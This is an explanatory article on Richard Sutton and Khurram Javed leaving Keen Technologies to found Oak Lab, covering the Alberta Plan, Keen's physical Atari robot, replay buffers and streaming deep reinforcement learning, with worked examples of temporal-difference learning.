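# Richard Sutton's move from Keen Technologies to Oak Lab, and the plan for an AI agent that never stops learning

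## What happened in July 2026, and the ideas needed to follow it

Oak Lab is an artificial intelligence company that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed started in July 2026. On Monday 13 July, both announced that they had left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the video-game programmer John Carmack, to start Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They left because they think current methods need "fundamentally new ideas", as Sutton put it on X. The new company is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Its founders' long-term goal is to build an agent (a system that receives observations, takes actions and pursues a goal) with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. The agent would learn and plan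 in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, and keep learning for as long as it ran. Most widely used AI models do all their learning before release.

Sutton and Andrew Barto made reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, into a field of research. Sutton studied psychology as an undergraduate at Stanford and in 1978 began working at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with Barto, who supervised his doctorate. In March 2025 the two won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for work that began in the 1980s. Their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, had been cited more than 75,000 times, according to ACM (2025), the society that gives the award. Sutton moved to the University of Alberta in Edmonton in 2003, founded its reinforcement learning laboratory, worked for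 DeepMind from 2017 to 2023 and then joined Keen. Many people outside his field know him for "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which he argued that AI advances through methods that improve with more computation and that built-in human knowledge tends to hold it back.

Javed studied software engineering in Islamabad, took a master's degree at Alberta under Martha White and began a doctorate under Sutton in 2021. He recalled in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's podcast interview with the founders about the new company, that he and Sutton were already collaborating when their project turned into a thesis proposal. He has long worked on the trouble networks have in retaining old knowledge. His CV lists a 2019 paper with White on training a network so that later learning does less damage to what it has already learned.

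Carmack co-founded the studio id Software, where he was lead programmer on Doom and Quake, and later became chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus (The Logic, *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive's startup to combat industry groupthink*). He founded Keen in 2022 to work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. Keen raised $20 million in its first funding round (Amii, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development*, 2023). The company stayed small, and its undated slide deck *Research Directions* lists six researchers, including Carmack, Sutton and Javed.

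### Reward, value and temporal-difference learning

Suppose a robot has to find its way to a charger. Several times a second it receives a camera image and a battery reading, and it chooses whether to roll forward, turn or stop. Its designers also give it a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Here the reward is −1 for every minute away from the charger. Nobody tells the robot which way to turn, which distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. The robot's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, which in this case means reaching the charger quickly.

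Reward alone is a poor guide to action. The robot receives a reward of −1 for a minute in the doorway of the charging room and the same for a minute at the far end of the building, even though the doorway is a much better place to be. The robot therefore needs an estimate of value, which is the total reward it can expect from a given situation onwards. If the trip from the doorway usually takes five minutes, the doorway has a value of −5. Once the robot has learned such values for each action it might take in each situation, it mostly takes the action with the highest value. It occasionally tries another action so that it can discover shortcuts.

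Most of the work is therefore learning the values. Temporal-difference learning, which ACM calls the foremost contribution of Barto and Sutton, corrects each prediction using the next one. The more obvious method is to wait until the robot reaches the charger, count the minutes, and then correct every estimate made along the route.

Suppose the robot is in the hall and currently values the hall at −10, meaning it expects the trip to take ten more minutes. It drives for one minute, receives a reward of −1 and arrives at the doorway, which it values at −5. The minute already spent and the five still to come add up to −6. This is a better estimate for the hall than −10 because one of the six minutes has already been measured and the robot forecast the other five from closer to its destination. The difference between the two estimates, −6 − (−10) = +4, is called the temporal-difference error.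 It means the trip is going four minutes better than the robot predicted. The robot then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new one, and that fraction is called the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the value of the hall rises by 0.4, from −10 to −9.6.

The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the general rule:

V(S) ← V(S) + α [R + γ V(S′) − V(S)]

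V(S) is the estimated value of the situation the agent has just left, R is the reward it received on the way, V(S′) is the estimated value of the situation it has reached, and α is the step size. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The example used γ = 1, so a later minute counts as much as an immediate one. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error.

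Correcting one guess with another works because the true value at the charger is known to be zero, since no minutes remain. That zero corrects the guess for the situation just before the charger, which in turn corrects the guess for the situation before it. Over repeated trips, accurate values spread backwards along the route.

The textbook shows the practical advantage with a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes he is still stuck on the highway and thinks he has another 25 to go. With temporal differences he starts moving his first estimate from 30 towards 50 while he sits in the jam, whereas under the wait-and-count method he can correct it only when he gets home. In a 1988 paper on the method, Sutton argued that it also needs less storage and less computing at any one moment than the conventional approach, and makes better use of experience. He traced the idea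 to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, which adjusted its evaluation of one board position based on its evaluation of the next. Needing less storage matters for Oak Lab because its methods are meant to learn from each moment as it arrives and keep no record of it.

### Weights, gradient descent and step size

A robot that only ever encountered a dozen situations could use a list with one value per place. But a robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so it needs a way to compute values for new images. A neural network does this with many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. Units in the middle of the network turn the raw image into features, which are quantities the rest of the network can use, such as whether there is a doorway ahead.

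A robot's network with one unit and two inputs is enough to show how the weights change. The first input equals 1 when the camera shows a grey floor, and the second equals 1 when it shows a certain poster on the wall. In the hall both are 1. The weight on the floor is −8 and the weight on the poster is −2, so the network gives the hall a value of −10, as before. When the robot then reaches the doorway, the error is +4.

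Gradient descent is the standard way to use such an error. For each weight, it calculates which direction of change would reduce the error, and how strongly, then moves the weight a little in that direction. With a single unit, the change in a weight equals the step size times the error times the input on that weight. With a step size of 0.1, each of the two weights rises by 0.1 × 4 × 1 = 0.4. They become −7.6 and −1.6, and the network now values the hall at −9.2. In a network with many layers, backpropagation (or backprop) finds each weight's share of the error by working back from the output to the input.

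The weight on the poster changed by exactly as much as the weight on the floor. The poster may have nothing to do with the distance to the charger, but the calculation can't determine that from one trip. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes this as spreading the blame for every error across all the parameters, so the network learns noise along with the real pattern. Oak Lab took up this problem in its first research post.

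The size of the step matters as much as its direction. In the hall, a step size of 0.5 would have taken the network to the new target, −6. A step size of 1 would have taken it to −2, overshooting the target by as much as it had originally fallen short, and any larger step size would have made the error grow with each repetition. Moving all the way to the target is also unwise, because a single trip may have been a fluke. On another day, the textbook's commuter gets stuck behind a slow truck and takes eight minutes longer over the last stretch than he predicted. A step size of 0.5 would add four minutes to his future forecasts for that stretch, which Sutton and Barto think is probably too much for a single delay. Very small steps avoid this problem but make learning slow. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight in the network, so whoever sets it has to choose one compromise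 for all of them.

### Training once, then freezing the weights

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that also learns by gradient descent, but its task is to predict the next word at each point in a vast body of text. When the model gives the actual next word a low probability, gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise that probability. A further phase of training makes the model useful. ACM notes that for ChatGPT this phase used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the model's answers supply the reward.

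After that the developers freeze the weights, so nothing users type changes them. The model can still respond to new information, because its output depends on its context, which is the conversation so far. A robot run this way would cope with a charger that had moved to the kitchen if somebody wrote it a note saying so and kept the note in view. Without the note, the robot would drive to the old spot, however many times it had been to the kitchen. Some models are exceptions. The Sequoia interview mentions the code-completion model of the company Cursor, which is periodically updated using its users' data. Javed accepts the training that comes before release, but he told Sequoia Capital that he objects to learning ending there.

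Anyone can already unfreeze a model's weights and continue training it with gradient descent, but this usually makes the model worse, for two separate reasons.

### Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge when a network trains on something new. Even the two-weight robot can suffer from it. Suppose it has practised in its home building until it correctly values the hall at −6, with a weight of −6 on the grey floor and 0 on the poster. It is then moved to a second building, which has the same grey floor, no poster, and a charger twenty minutes away. Over many trips, gradient descent lowers the floor's weight to −20, the correct value there. Because the poster is absent, its input is 0 and its weight doesn't change. When the robot returns home, its network gives the old hall a value of −20, although the correct value is still −6.

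The network could have fit both buildings. Weights of −20 on the floor and +14 on the poster would give −20 in the second building and −6 at home. Gradient descent did not find these weights because it reduces the error on the examples it is trained on, and for weeks none came from home. Mixing in stored images of the old hall would have solved the problem. Storing past experience and training on it repeatedly is called replay, and the memory and computing it needs grow with the amount the agent has to remember. In a large network, the damage can also happen faster than in this example. Javed said in the interview that updating a whole model on one new sample damages the knowledge already in it, which is why Cursor pools the data of many users into a large batch before each update.

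Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. Imagine that the robot, now with a network of realistic size, has worked in a hundred buildings one after the other. In the first few, it found the charger within a day. In the hundredth, it needs weeks or never finds it, although the building is no harder than the others and a new robot learns it in a day.

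One way this can happen is that units get stuck at zero. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is below zero. Long training can push a unit's weights so far that the sum is below zero for every image the robot meets. Small changes to those weights then have no effect on the output, so gradient descent doesn't change them. The unit is dead unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. In Sutton's account, from the Sequoia interview, a network's initial random weights give it varied features to build on, but ordinary backprop never adds new ones, and the variety runs out over long learning.

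The two failures need different tests and different remedies. Taking the robot back to the first building tests for forgetting. Putting it in a new building beside a factory-fresh robot and comparing how fast they learn tests for loss of plasticity. A robot can fail either test and pass the other. It may learn every new building in a day but forget the previous one each time, or it may still find its way around the first building but fail to learn the next. Replaying stored images of the old hall protects what the robot learned there, but it doesn't help a unit that outputs zero on those images too.

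## 2003 to 2023: Edmonton, the Alberta Plan and the partnership with John Carmack

Sutton moved to Edmonton in August 2003, during an AI winter, a period when money and jobs in the field are scarce. He had been ill with melanoma since 1999, and his doctors gave him a poor prognosis. He told Sequoia Capital that he was in another remission and, since he wasn't dying, thought he might as well look for a job. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton* lists three further reasons: the University of Alberta offered him a tenured post, it was hiring impressive people, and he disliked American politics after the invasion of Iraq. His task was to launch a $6.75 million AI program.

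Reinforcement learning had a poor reputation at the time. Marc Bellemare, who came from Montreal in 2007 to do a doctorate, remembers people calling it "the discipline that doesn't work", as Hemmadi (2025) reports in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*. By then Sutton and his fellow professors had a lab of about 30 people inside the provincial AI centre that later became Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. The centre produced many graduates, but the province had little work for them. Brian Tanner, one of the students, left without his doctorate and ran a fire-safety company in Winnipeg.

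Others went to DeepMind, then a little-known startup in London. Vlad Mnih, who had earned his master's degree at Alberta, led the team whose program learned to play Atari games from the screen. David Silver, whose doctorate Sutton supervised, headed reinforcement learning at DeepMind when its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

### DeepMind's Edmonton office

In July 2017 DeepMind, by then part of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a research office in Edmonton, its first outside Britain. According to DeepMind, Sutton had been the company's first adviser, in 2010. He ran the office with two other University of Alberta professors, Michael Bowling, who had helped build a poker program that beat professionals, and Patrick Pilarski, who works on robotic limbs. All three kept their university posts. The staff grew from 10 to 27. Sutton's groups worked on the foundations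 of reinforcement learning, and Bowling's on game-playing systems.

In a 2021 interview, Sutton described his work at DeepMind as long-term basic research and said that DeepMind and Alphabet understood this (Snyder and Hemmadi, 2023, *Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*). But in 2025 he told Hemmadi that he had never managed to persuade DeepMind's senior leaders to focus on systems that learn continually. These statements can both be true, since a company may tolerate research for years without adopting it.

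DeepMind closed the office in January 2023, days after Google announced about 12,000 job cuts. An internal memo offered the researchers and engineers posts at other sites, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* (2023). Edmonton was DeepMind's only site outside a Google-managed building, which made it more expensive to run, according to a Google spokesperson. That explains why Edmonton closed while Montreal and Toronto stayed open, but there may also have been a second motive. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, Google was rushing to respond, and the Edmonton office did not work on language models. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, told Snyder and Hemmadi that a new focus on language models might have come at the expense of other research, though he stressed that he was speaking as an outsider.

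Tanner, who had sold his company and come back to join the office, had just drafted a proposal to find out how much reinforcement learning could improve language models. The closure ended the project. Leading AI companies now use reinforcement learning for this purpose.

Sutton thought the closure was "really worse for them than it is for us", as Snyder (2023) reports in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind*. He and his colleagues could now concentrate on a research programme they had published the previous summer.

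### The commitments of the Alberta Plan

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski laid out five to ten years of work toward building agents that live a long time in a world vastly more complex than themselves and learn to predict and control what they sense. They want the initial design to be as simple as possible and any complexity in the agent to come from its long contact with a complex world.

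Sutton and colleagues commit first to ordinary experience, meaning that the agent learns only from its observations, actions and reward. The robot looking for its charger could use its camera, its own movements and the minutes it spends away from the charger, but nobody would give it a floor plan or labelled photographs. Sutton and colleagues accept that human help can improve an AI's performance, but they give it low priority because methods that rely on it typically fail to scale with computing power.

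Sutton and colleagues call their second commitment temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's algorithms work the same way at every moment. An agent that learns at all therefore learns on every time step, and the same holds for planning and for building new features. With no training phase, there is no point at which a developer would freeze the weights. They argue for uniformity partly because it is convenient, since it leaves fewer possible designs to search through, and they see no reason not to try it. That justifies an experiment, but it isn't evidence that uniform agents do better. They admit that some situations may call for an exception.

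The third commitment concerns limited computation. However fast computers become, an agent will always have less computing power than it could use, and it has to act in time. A robot rolling towards a staircase can't spend ten seconds working out the best move. Sutton and colleagues therefore have the agent respond on every time step using a fast policy, a learned rule that maps each situation to an action. Slower planning runs in the background and gradually improves the policy. The researchers also pay special attention to worlds that contain other agents, which may cooperate, compete or change their behaviour in response.

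The Alberta Plan starts from an agent with four parts, all of which it may learn. Perception condenses past experience into a summary of the present situation. Policies choose actions, value functions estimate how much reward will follow, and a world model predicts what an action will lead to. In 2022, researchers understood best how an agent could learn values and policies, and probably understood least how it could learn perception. Engineers could design perception by hand, for example by having a program remember the last four frames of an Atari game, but how an agent should learn its own was still an open question.

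### The twelve steps

The twelve steps begin with separate abilities and later combine them into complete agents. Each difficulty first appears in the simplest setting that contains it. Sutton and colleagues expected researchers to work on the steps out of order. They did not rate progress on each step, so the status given here is inferred from their remarks on existing methods and open questions. They presented none of the steps as solved.

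| Step | What it must deliver | State in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Continual supervised learning with given features | A learner that follows a changing target indefinitely and sets its own step sizes | Partly solved: several step-size algorithms existed, but the effect of rescaling inputs during learning was unsettled |
| 2. Feature finding | A way to build new features from old ones and discard the least promising | Open |
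| 3. Continual prediction | The first two abilities in a real-time stream of experience, with predictions of many signals besides reward | Partly solved: prediction methods existed, but learned perception was open |
| 4. Continual control | A learner that also chooses actions, reliably and without end | Partly solved: the parts existed, but their interaction still needed work |
| 5. Average-reward prediction | Predictions suited to a life without an end point | Partly solved: two formulations, possibly combinable |
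| 6. Continuing control problems | Test problems that never restart | Partly solved: a handful existed, and many standard tests needed converting |
| 7. Planning with average reward | Planning methods for the same endless setting | Open, though older planning methods offered a base |
| 8. First prototype | One agent that combines continual learning, feature finding, a world model and planning | Open: earlier systems combined some of these |
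| 9. Search control and exploration | Rules for what to plan about first | Partly solved: early methods, with some attempts to generalize them |
| 10. Second prototype | An agent that sets itself subtasks and plans with extended actions | Open, with early research under way |
| 11. Third prototype, OaK | An agent that keeps replacing its least useful abstractions | Open |
| 12. Intelligence amplification | An agent that improves the decisions of a person or another agent | Open, with one preliminary example |

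Step 1 is the most precisely specified. The learner receives an endless series of examples, each with some inputs and a correct answer y*. From the weighted inputs and a constant it computes its own answer, y. The true relation between inputs and answers drifts slowly, and there is random noise on top, so no final set of weights would stay correct. After each example the learner changes every weight by the rule

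wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ (y* − y) x̃ᵢ

The two-weight robot learned in almost the same way, but here each weight has its own step size, αᵢ, which an algorithm has to find instead of a human expert. The learner also rescales each input to get x̃ᵢ, by subtracting the input's running average and dividing by a running estimate of its typical spread. Without rescaling, a camera signal that ranges from 0 to 255 would change its weight far more than one that ranges from 0 to 1.

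Separate step sizes let the learner record which inputs matter. If the poster in the hall has nothing to do with the distance to the charger, the step size for its weight should shrink until the robot hardly adjusts that weight. Sutton and colleagues call learning this kind of relevance arguably the most challenging issue in representation learning. According to Hemmadi, Sutton was still working on step 1 in September 2025, which is slow for a plan with a horizon of five to ten years, even though its steps may overlap.

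In step 2 the inputs are no longer fixed. The learner has room for a limited number of features, and a new one takes up a place that an old one could have kept while the learner finds out whether it is useful. Sutton and colleagues expected the answer to be some form of generate and test, which means proposing new features and keeping those that turn out useful. They left open how to propose good candidates and when to give up on an old feature.

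In Step 4 the learner begins to act. Its actor chooses what to do, and its critic estimates values and uses them to correct the actor. Steps 5 and 6 deal with tasks that don't end. Most test problems, such as games, end with a total score. A robot that works for years never gets a final score, so Sutton and colleagues have it maximize its average reward per time step. If that average is −0.4 per minute, a minute away from the charger (reward −1) is 0.6 worse than usual, and a minute at the charger (reward 0) is 0.4 better.

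From step 7, the agent also plans. It uses its world model to imagine the results of actions and corrects its values much as it would after real experience. The order in which it considers situations matters a great deal, and step 9 deals with that order. If the charger has moved, the robot should first revise its values for the rooms next to the old and new spots, then for the rooms that lead to those. Revising rooms in random order would waste most of the effort.

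Sutton and colleagues warned that the first prototype, in step 8, would be weak and perhaps not very impressive, because its model predicts only one time step ahead. A robot that makes five decisions a second would have to chain 3,000 predictions to plan a ten-minute trip. Step 10 addresses this with options, which are ways of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as driving until the robot reaches a doorway. The agent's model can predict the outcome of the whole drive at once. The agent is supposed to invent its own options by turning its most useful features into goals. In step 11, OaK would keep testing these options and replacing the ones that don't help.

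The Alberta Plan specifies only its first few steps in anything close to full detail. Sutton and his colleagues acknowledged that the last steps were less concrete and would probably change a lot.

### Keen Technologies and the case for a small team

Carmack came to AI as a programmer. Around 2019 he spent a week alone with a computer and a stack of reference material, building the basic methods of machine learning from scratch, as he recalled in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. OpenAI then tried to hire him. He asked its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, for a reading list, received about 40 papers and worked through them all. He had considered cheap nuclear fission as his next project, he said in the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *John Carmack*, but that would have meant politics and larger teams.

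Keen announced its $20 million round in August 2022. The lead investors were Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, co-founder of the startup Cue, according to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup*. Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory also invested, as did the chip designer Jim Keller, according to Amii. Carmack could have funded Keen himself, but he thought having other people's money at stake would make him more disciplined. In December he left Meta to work on Keen full-time.

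He thought a few people could matter mainly because he expected the program for general intelligence to be short. He estimated tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome browser. He argued that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, of which perhaps 40 megabytes specify the brain. The core code of a large model such as GPT-3 is also short. He guessed that fewer than six important insights were missing, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope.

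The argument about DNA is weaker than it looks, because it only limits how long the recipe for a brain needs to be. A short recipe can still be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one. Carmack also had no way to count the missing insights. He conceded in September 2023 that "we don't even have line of sight" and that nobody could yet list the problems to solve, as Snyder (2023) reports in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry 'groupthink'*.

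Carmack's better argument was that the large laboratories were too alike. They hired from the same pool of researchers, and when one released an image generator, the others followed within months. He compared himself to one of the random starting points that machine-learning researchers use when they don't know where a good solution lies. He thought somebody should be searching elsewhere, even if each such search would probably fail. Large companies are also tempted to stop at the first profitable product, whereas he planned for no near-term business.

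This reasoning doesn't require Keen to be the likely winner. Carmack put the chance of clear signs of general intelligence at about 60 percent by 2030 and 95 percent by 2050, but those figures covered the whole field. He put his own chance of success at a couple of percent, which he considered a reasonable bet on a prize worth trillions of dollars.

### The partnership of September 2023

In May 2023 Sutton announced plans for a non-profit that would carry out the Alberta Plan and build on the work of the closed DeepMind office, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). He co-founded it that November as the Openmind Research Institute, to support young researchers away from the pressures of universities and industry. Huawei Canada provided $4.8 million. The results would be open, and neither Openmind nor Huawei would claim intellectual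 property, according to Academica Group's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*. Canada had restricted Huawei's work with universities in 2021, but the company could still fund individual researchers. Openmind said Huawei would have no influence on its research.

On 25 September 2023, Sutton and Carmack announced at Amii's headquarters that Sutton would join Keen Technologies, which then had five people. He kept his professorship and his role at Amii. Their stated goal was a "genuine AI prototype by 2030", including what Amii called signs of life. Carmack told Snyder he was thinking of something with the general intelligence of a toddler or young child. He had argued earlier that once such a system existed, engineers and developmental psychologists could study and teach it.

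Sutton called it "truly audacious" to think that Keen could compete with companies that had thousands of technical staff and were spending billions, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023). He thought it could, or could at least make a contribution. Carmack sounded more confident. He said that nobody could see the whole solution, but that not that much was left to do and something big would be publicly visible in six to eight years, as Thubron reports in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*. The forecast rested largely on his intuition, since it is hard to know how much work is left when nobody can see the whole solution.

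Sutton and Carmack wanted different things from success. Sutton spoke of fundamental questions, such as what it means to be a person and what a civilization should aspire to. Carmack also described himself as an unashamed capitalist and said the work could make him a trillionaire.

Their methods differed as well. Sutton began with a theory of what a mind has to do and derived from it a list of twelve research problems, which he published. Carmack built small experiments, borrowed from forgotten papers of the 1970s to 1990s, and tried to disprove his own ideas as fast as he could. But both were looking for a simple program that becomes capable through scale and experience. Carmack had also concluded before Sutton joined him that a real mind would have to keep learning throughout its life, though he had no list like Sutton's of the problems to solve first.

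Sutton and Carmack disagreed more about working in real time. Sutton and his colleagues had designed their agent around a short, fixed time step, because the world keeps changing while the agent computes. In 2022 Carmack, who had spent most of his career building virtual worlds, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that simulations could provide much of what an AI needs to learn, and that having to operate in real time with physical objects was "an enormous handicap".

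## 2023 to 2026: learning in real time at Keen and in Edmonton

By 2025 Carmack no longer treated real time as a handicap. In a talk at the Upper Bound conference that year, he argued that AI research had become too comfortable with simulations that work like turn-based games. He described a robot that plays Atari games with a camera and a mechanical joystick, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025).

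In the Keen Technologies slides for the talk, Carmack listed his missteps: he had started at too low a level, put off larger experiments for too long and spent time on the Sega Master System, a 1980s games console. He had also planned to have agents learn from video, but decided that could wait. Atari games appealed to him because researchers had studied them for years. Programs could already get high scores on most of them given enough playing time, but he thought many critical questions were still open.

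In the usual simulator, the game stops after every frame until the agent's program has picked an action. Keen instead runs the game on its own clock, and the agent has to keep up. Carmack found that the top agents from simulation did poorly once he added a delay between when an agent chooses an action and when it takes effect. Some of these agents learn to predict the effects of the action they have just chosen, but with a delay, the next few images show the effects of earlier actions. Temporal-difference learning still worked with the delay.

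### Physical Atari

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished system. A camera films a five-inch screen, a desktop computer chooses an action, and three small motors work the stick and fire button of an ordinary Atari controller. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, runs the games in place of the original console. It also shows the reward as a printed-looking code beside the game, because reading the score from the picture was the trickiest part of the project. Anyone with a 3D printer can build the set-up for under $1,000.

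Wear was a constant problem. The plastic gears in the first motors wore out. Then the controllers did, because the robot jerked the stick harder than people do. The team fitted metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that cuts a motor's torque for a millisecond when it draws too much current. After that the robots ran for weeks.

About 165 milliseconds pass between a picture appearing on the screen and the controller registering the robot's response, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. That delay is close to a human reaction time. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so it advances about ten frames during the delay, and in Pong the agent has to aim for where the ball will be. Its network therefore receives a running summary of its recent actions along with the camera image. The agent sends each action as soon as it is chosen, then learns in the time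 left before the next image.

The agent learned all six games the team tried: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. The team ran each game at least four times, for five and a half hours each time. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The team measured average reward, which doesn't show how well the robot plays compared with a person. In his 2025 talk, Carmack had said only that human-level play looked feasible.

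A second experiment bears more directly on continual learning. The team let agents learn for six hours, froze their policies and tested them on the same robot and on a second one of identical design. The agents did worse on the second robot in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept missing the ball by a small margin. In two games, the team then let the agent continue learning on the second robot, and its play improved. Tiny differences between machines can therefore make a frozen policy perform worse, and further learning can reverse at least some of the decline. Two games are a small sample, though, and the agent that improved relied on replay, which Sutton ultimately wants to avoid.

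### How replay works and what it costs

Suppose the robot looking for its charger drives from the hall to the doorway. A program with replay adds one record to a list called the replay buffer. The record contains the image of the hall, the action, the reward of −1 and the image of the doorway. When the list is full, the program deletes the oldest record. Every few steps it draws a batch of records at random, calculates the temporal-difference error for each with the network's current weights, and changes the weights by the average of the resulting corrections. Drawing a record doesn't remove it from the list, so the program may use this one again tomorrow.

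DeepMind's DQN, the Atari-playing program that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, kept a million such records, and replay became standard in deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered networks. A robot in a long corridor receives hundreds of nearly identical images in a row. If it learned from them in order, its network would adjust to the corridor and get worse everywhere else. A random batch mixes the corridor with the rest of the building, and averaging over the batch reduces the effect of flukes. Reusing records also lets the network learn more from experience that was slow to collect, and graphics chips process batches efficiently.

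The agent for Keen's robot reduces each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels in three colours, or about 49 kilobytes. Storing 30 of these images a second without compression would take 127 gigabytes of memory a day, or 46 terabytes a year. After every four frames, the agent trains on 16 records, 12 of them drawn at random from the buffer, so up to three quarters of its training computation goes into old experience.

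Replay can also delay learning, because the agent learns nothing from an event until the program draws it (Elelimy and White, 2026, *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). With a million records and 16 purely random draws every four frames, a given record would come up about once every 2.3 hours at Keen's frame rate. Keen's agent avoids this delay by reserving four places in each batch for the newest records, a remedy Shangtong Zhang and Sutton studied in 2017. Random draws also break up the order of events, which makes it harder to learn that something the robot did a minute ago caused what is happening now.

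### Why learning without replay used to fail

A streaming learner uses each moment of experience once, as it arrives, and then discards it. The classic reinforcement learning algorithms, including temporal-difference learning, worked this way. They did well with lists of values or a single layer of weights, but with deep networks they usually learned poorly or failed altogether. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024), Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood of the University of Alberta and Amii named this problem the stream barrier.

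They blamed instability more than the waste of discarding experience. An image that strongly activates many units can produce a huge change in the weights. In a batch, other examples would dilute that change, but a streaming learner applies it in full and must continue with the damaged network. Successive corrections may also point in opposite directions, so no single step size suits them all. The typical size of the inputs, the rewards and the signals inside the network also keeps shifting as the agent reaches new situations.

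Streaming learners also need a way to pass information back quickly. When the robot finds that the doorway is four minutes better than expected, plain temporal-difference learning corrects only the hall. The lobby before it has to wait for another trip. Eligibility traces, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, solve this with one extra number per weight, a fading record of how much that weight contributed to recent predictions:

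z ← γλz + ∇V(S)

w ← w + αδz

Here z is the trace, ∇V(S) is how strongly each weight affects the current prediction, δ is the temporal-difference error, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the trace fades. Suppose the robot stores one value for each place, with a step size of 0.1, γ = 1 and λ = 0.8. An error of +4 then raises the value of the hall by 0.4, the lobby by 0.32 and the place before the lobby by 0.256. The memory this takes depends on the number of weights and doesn't grow with how long the robot runs. But traces can build up, and a large trace multiplied by a large error gives the kind of update that wrecks a deep network.

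### The 2024 result

Elsayed and colleagues put a limit on each update. They started from a measure called the effective step size, the share of the current error that an update removes. In the two-weight example from the hall, a step size of 0.1 removed a fifth of the error and a step size of 0.5 removed all of it. Ideally the learner would try out an update, check how much of the error it removes and shrink the step until the share is small enough. Each check means running the network again, however, so they used a cautious shortcut:

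α′ = α / max(1, ακ · max(|δ|, 1) · ‖z‖₁)

The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the traces, and κ is a safety factor. Suppose α = 1 and κ = 2. At the start of a trip, both traces in the hall equal 1, so their sum is 2, and the error is 4. The step size shrinks to 1/16, so each weight moves by 0.25 and the value rises from −10 to −9.5. If the error were 40, each weight would still move by 0.25. However large the error, the movements of all the weights can never add up to more than 1/κ, which is 0.5 here.

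The agent combined the update limit with several older techniques. It rescales its observations and rewards, keeps the signals in each layer of the network within a standard range, and starts with about 90 percent of its weights at zero so that learning about one situation interferes less with others. When Elsayed and colleagues replaced the update limit with a well-tuned standard optimizer, the agent stopped improving. It also stopped improving when they removed the data rescaling. Starting with ordinary weights only slowed its improvement.

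The 2024 tests used the same settings for everything from simulated walking bodies to Atari. The main comparisons were with DQN and SAC, which both use a large replay buffer, and PPO, which collects a batch of recent experience, trains on it and discards it. On some tasks with a simulated dog, the streaming agent had the best results of any method without a world model. Over 20 million steps, the streaming agent kept improving, while PPO got worse on every task tested. On Atari, the streaming method beat DQN in nine games and lost in six.

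A 2026 revision gives a fuller comparison, covering 58 Atari games and 50 tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies. On each task, a score of 0 means no better than random behaviour, and 1 means the best average result of any method compared.

| Tasks | Method | Experience kept | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Stream-SARSA (new) | None | 0.975 |
| Atari | DQN | 1 million records | 0.662 |
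| Atari | Q-learning (older streaming method) | None | 0.148 |
| Atari | DQN without a real buffer | 1 record | below 0.001 |
| Control | Better of SAC and PPO on each task | 1 million records or 2,048 steps | 1.0 |
| Control | Stream-RAC (new) | None | 0.519 |
| Control | PPO without a real batch | 1 step | 0.072 |
| Control | SAC without a real buffer | 1 record | 0.044 |

The new streaming methods did far better than the old ones, even though Elsayed and colleagues gave the old ones the best of 30 settings on each task. The comparison with replay is less clear. Beating DQN doesn't put streaming level with the best replay methods, because DQN dates from 2015 and researchers have since built much stronger replay-based programs for Atari. On the control tasks, streaming did clearly worse than the better of SAC and PPO. That comparison favors SAC and PPO, since nobody would know beforehand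 which to choose, but on half the tasks Stream-RAC still achieved only about half of the best known improvement or less.

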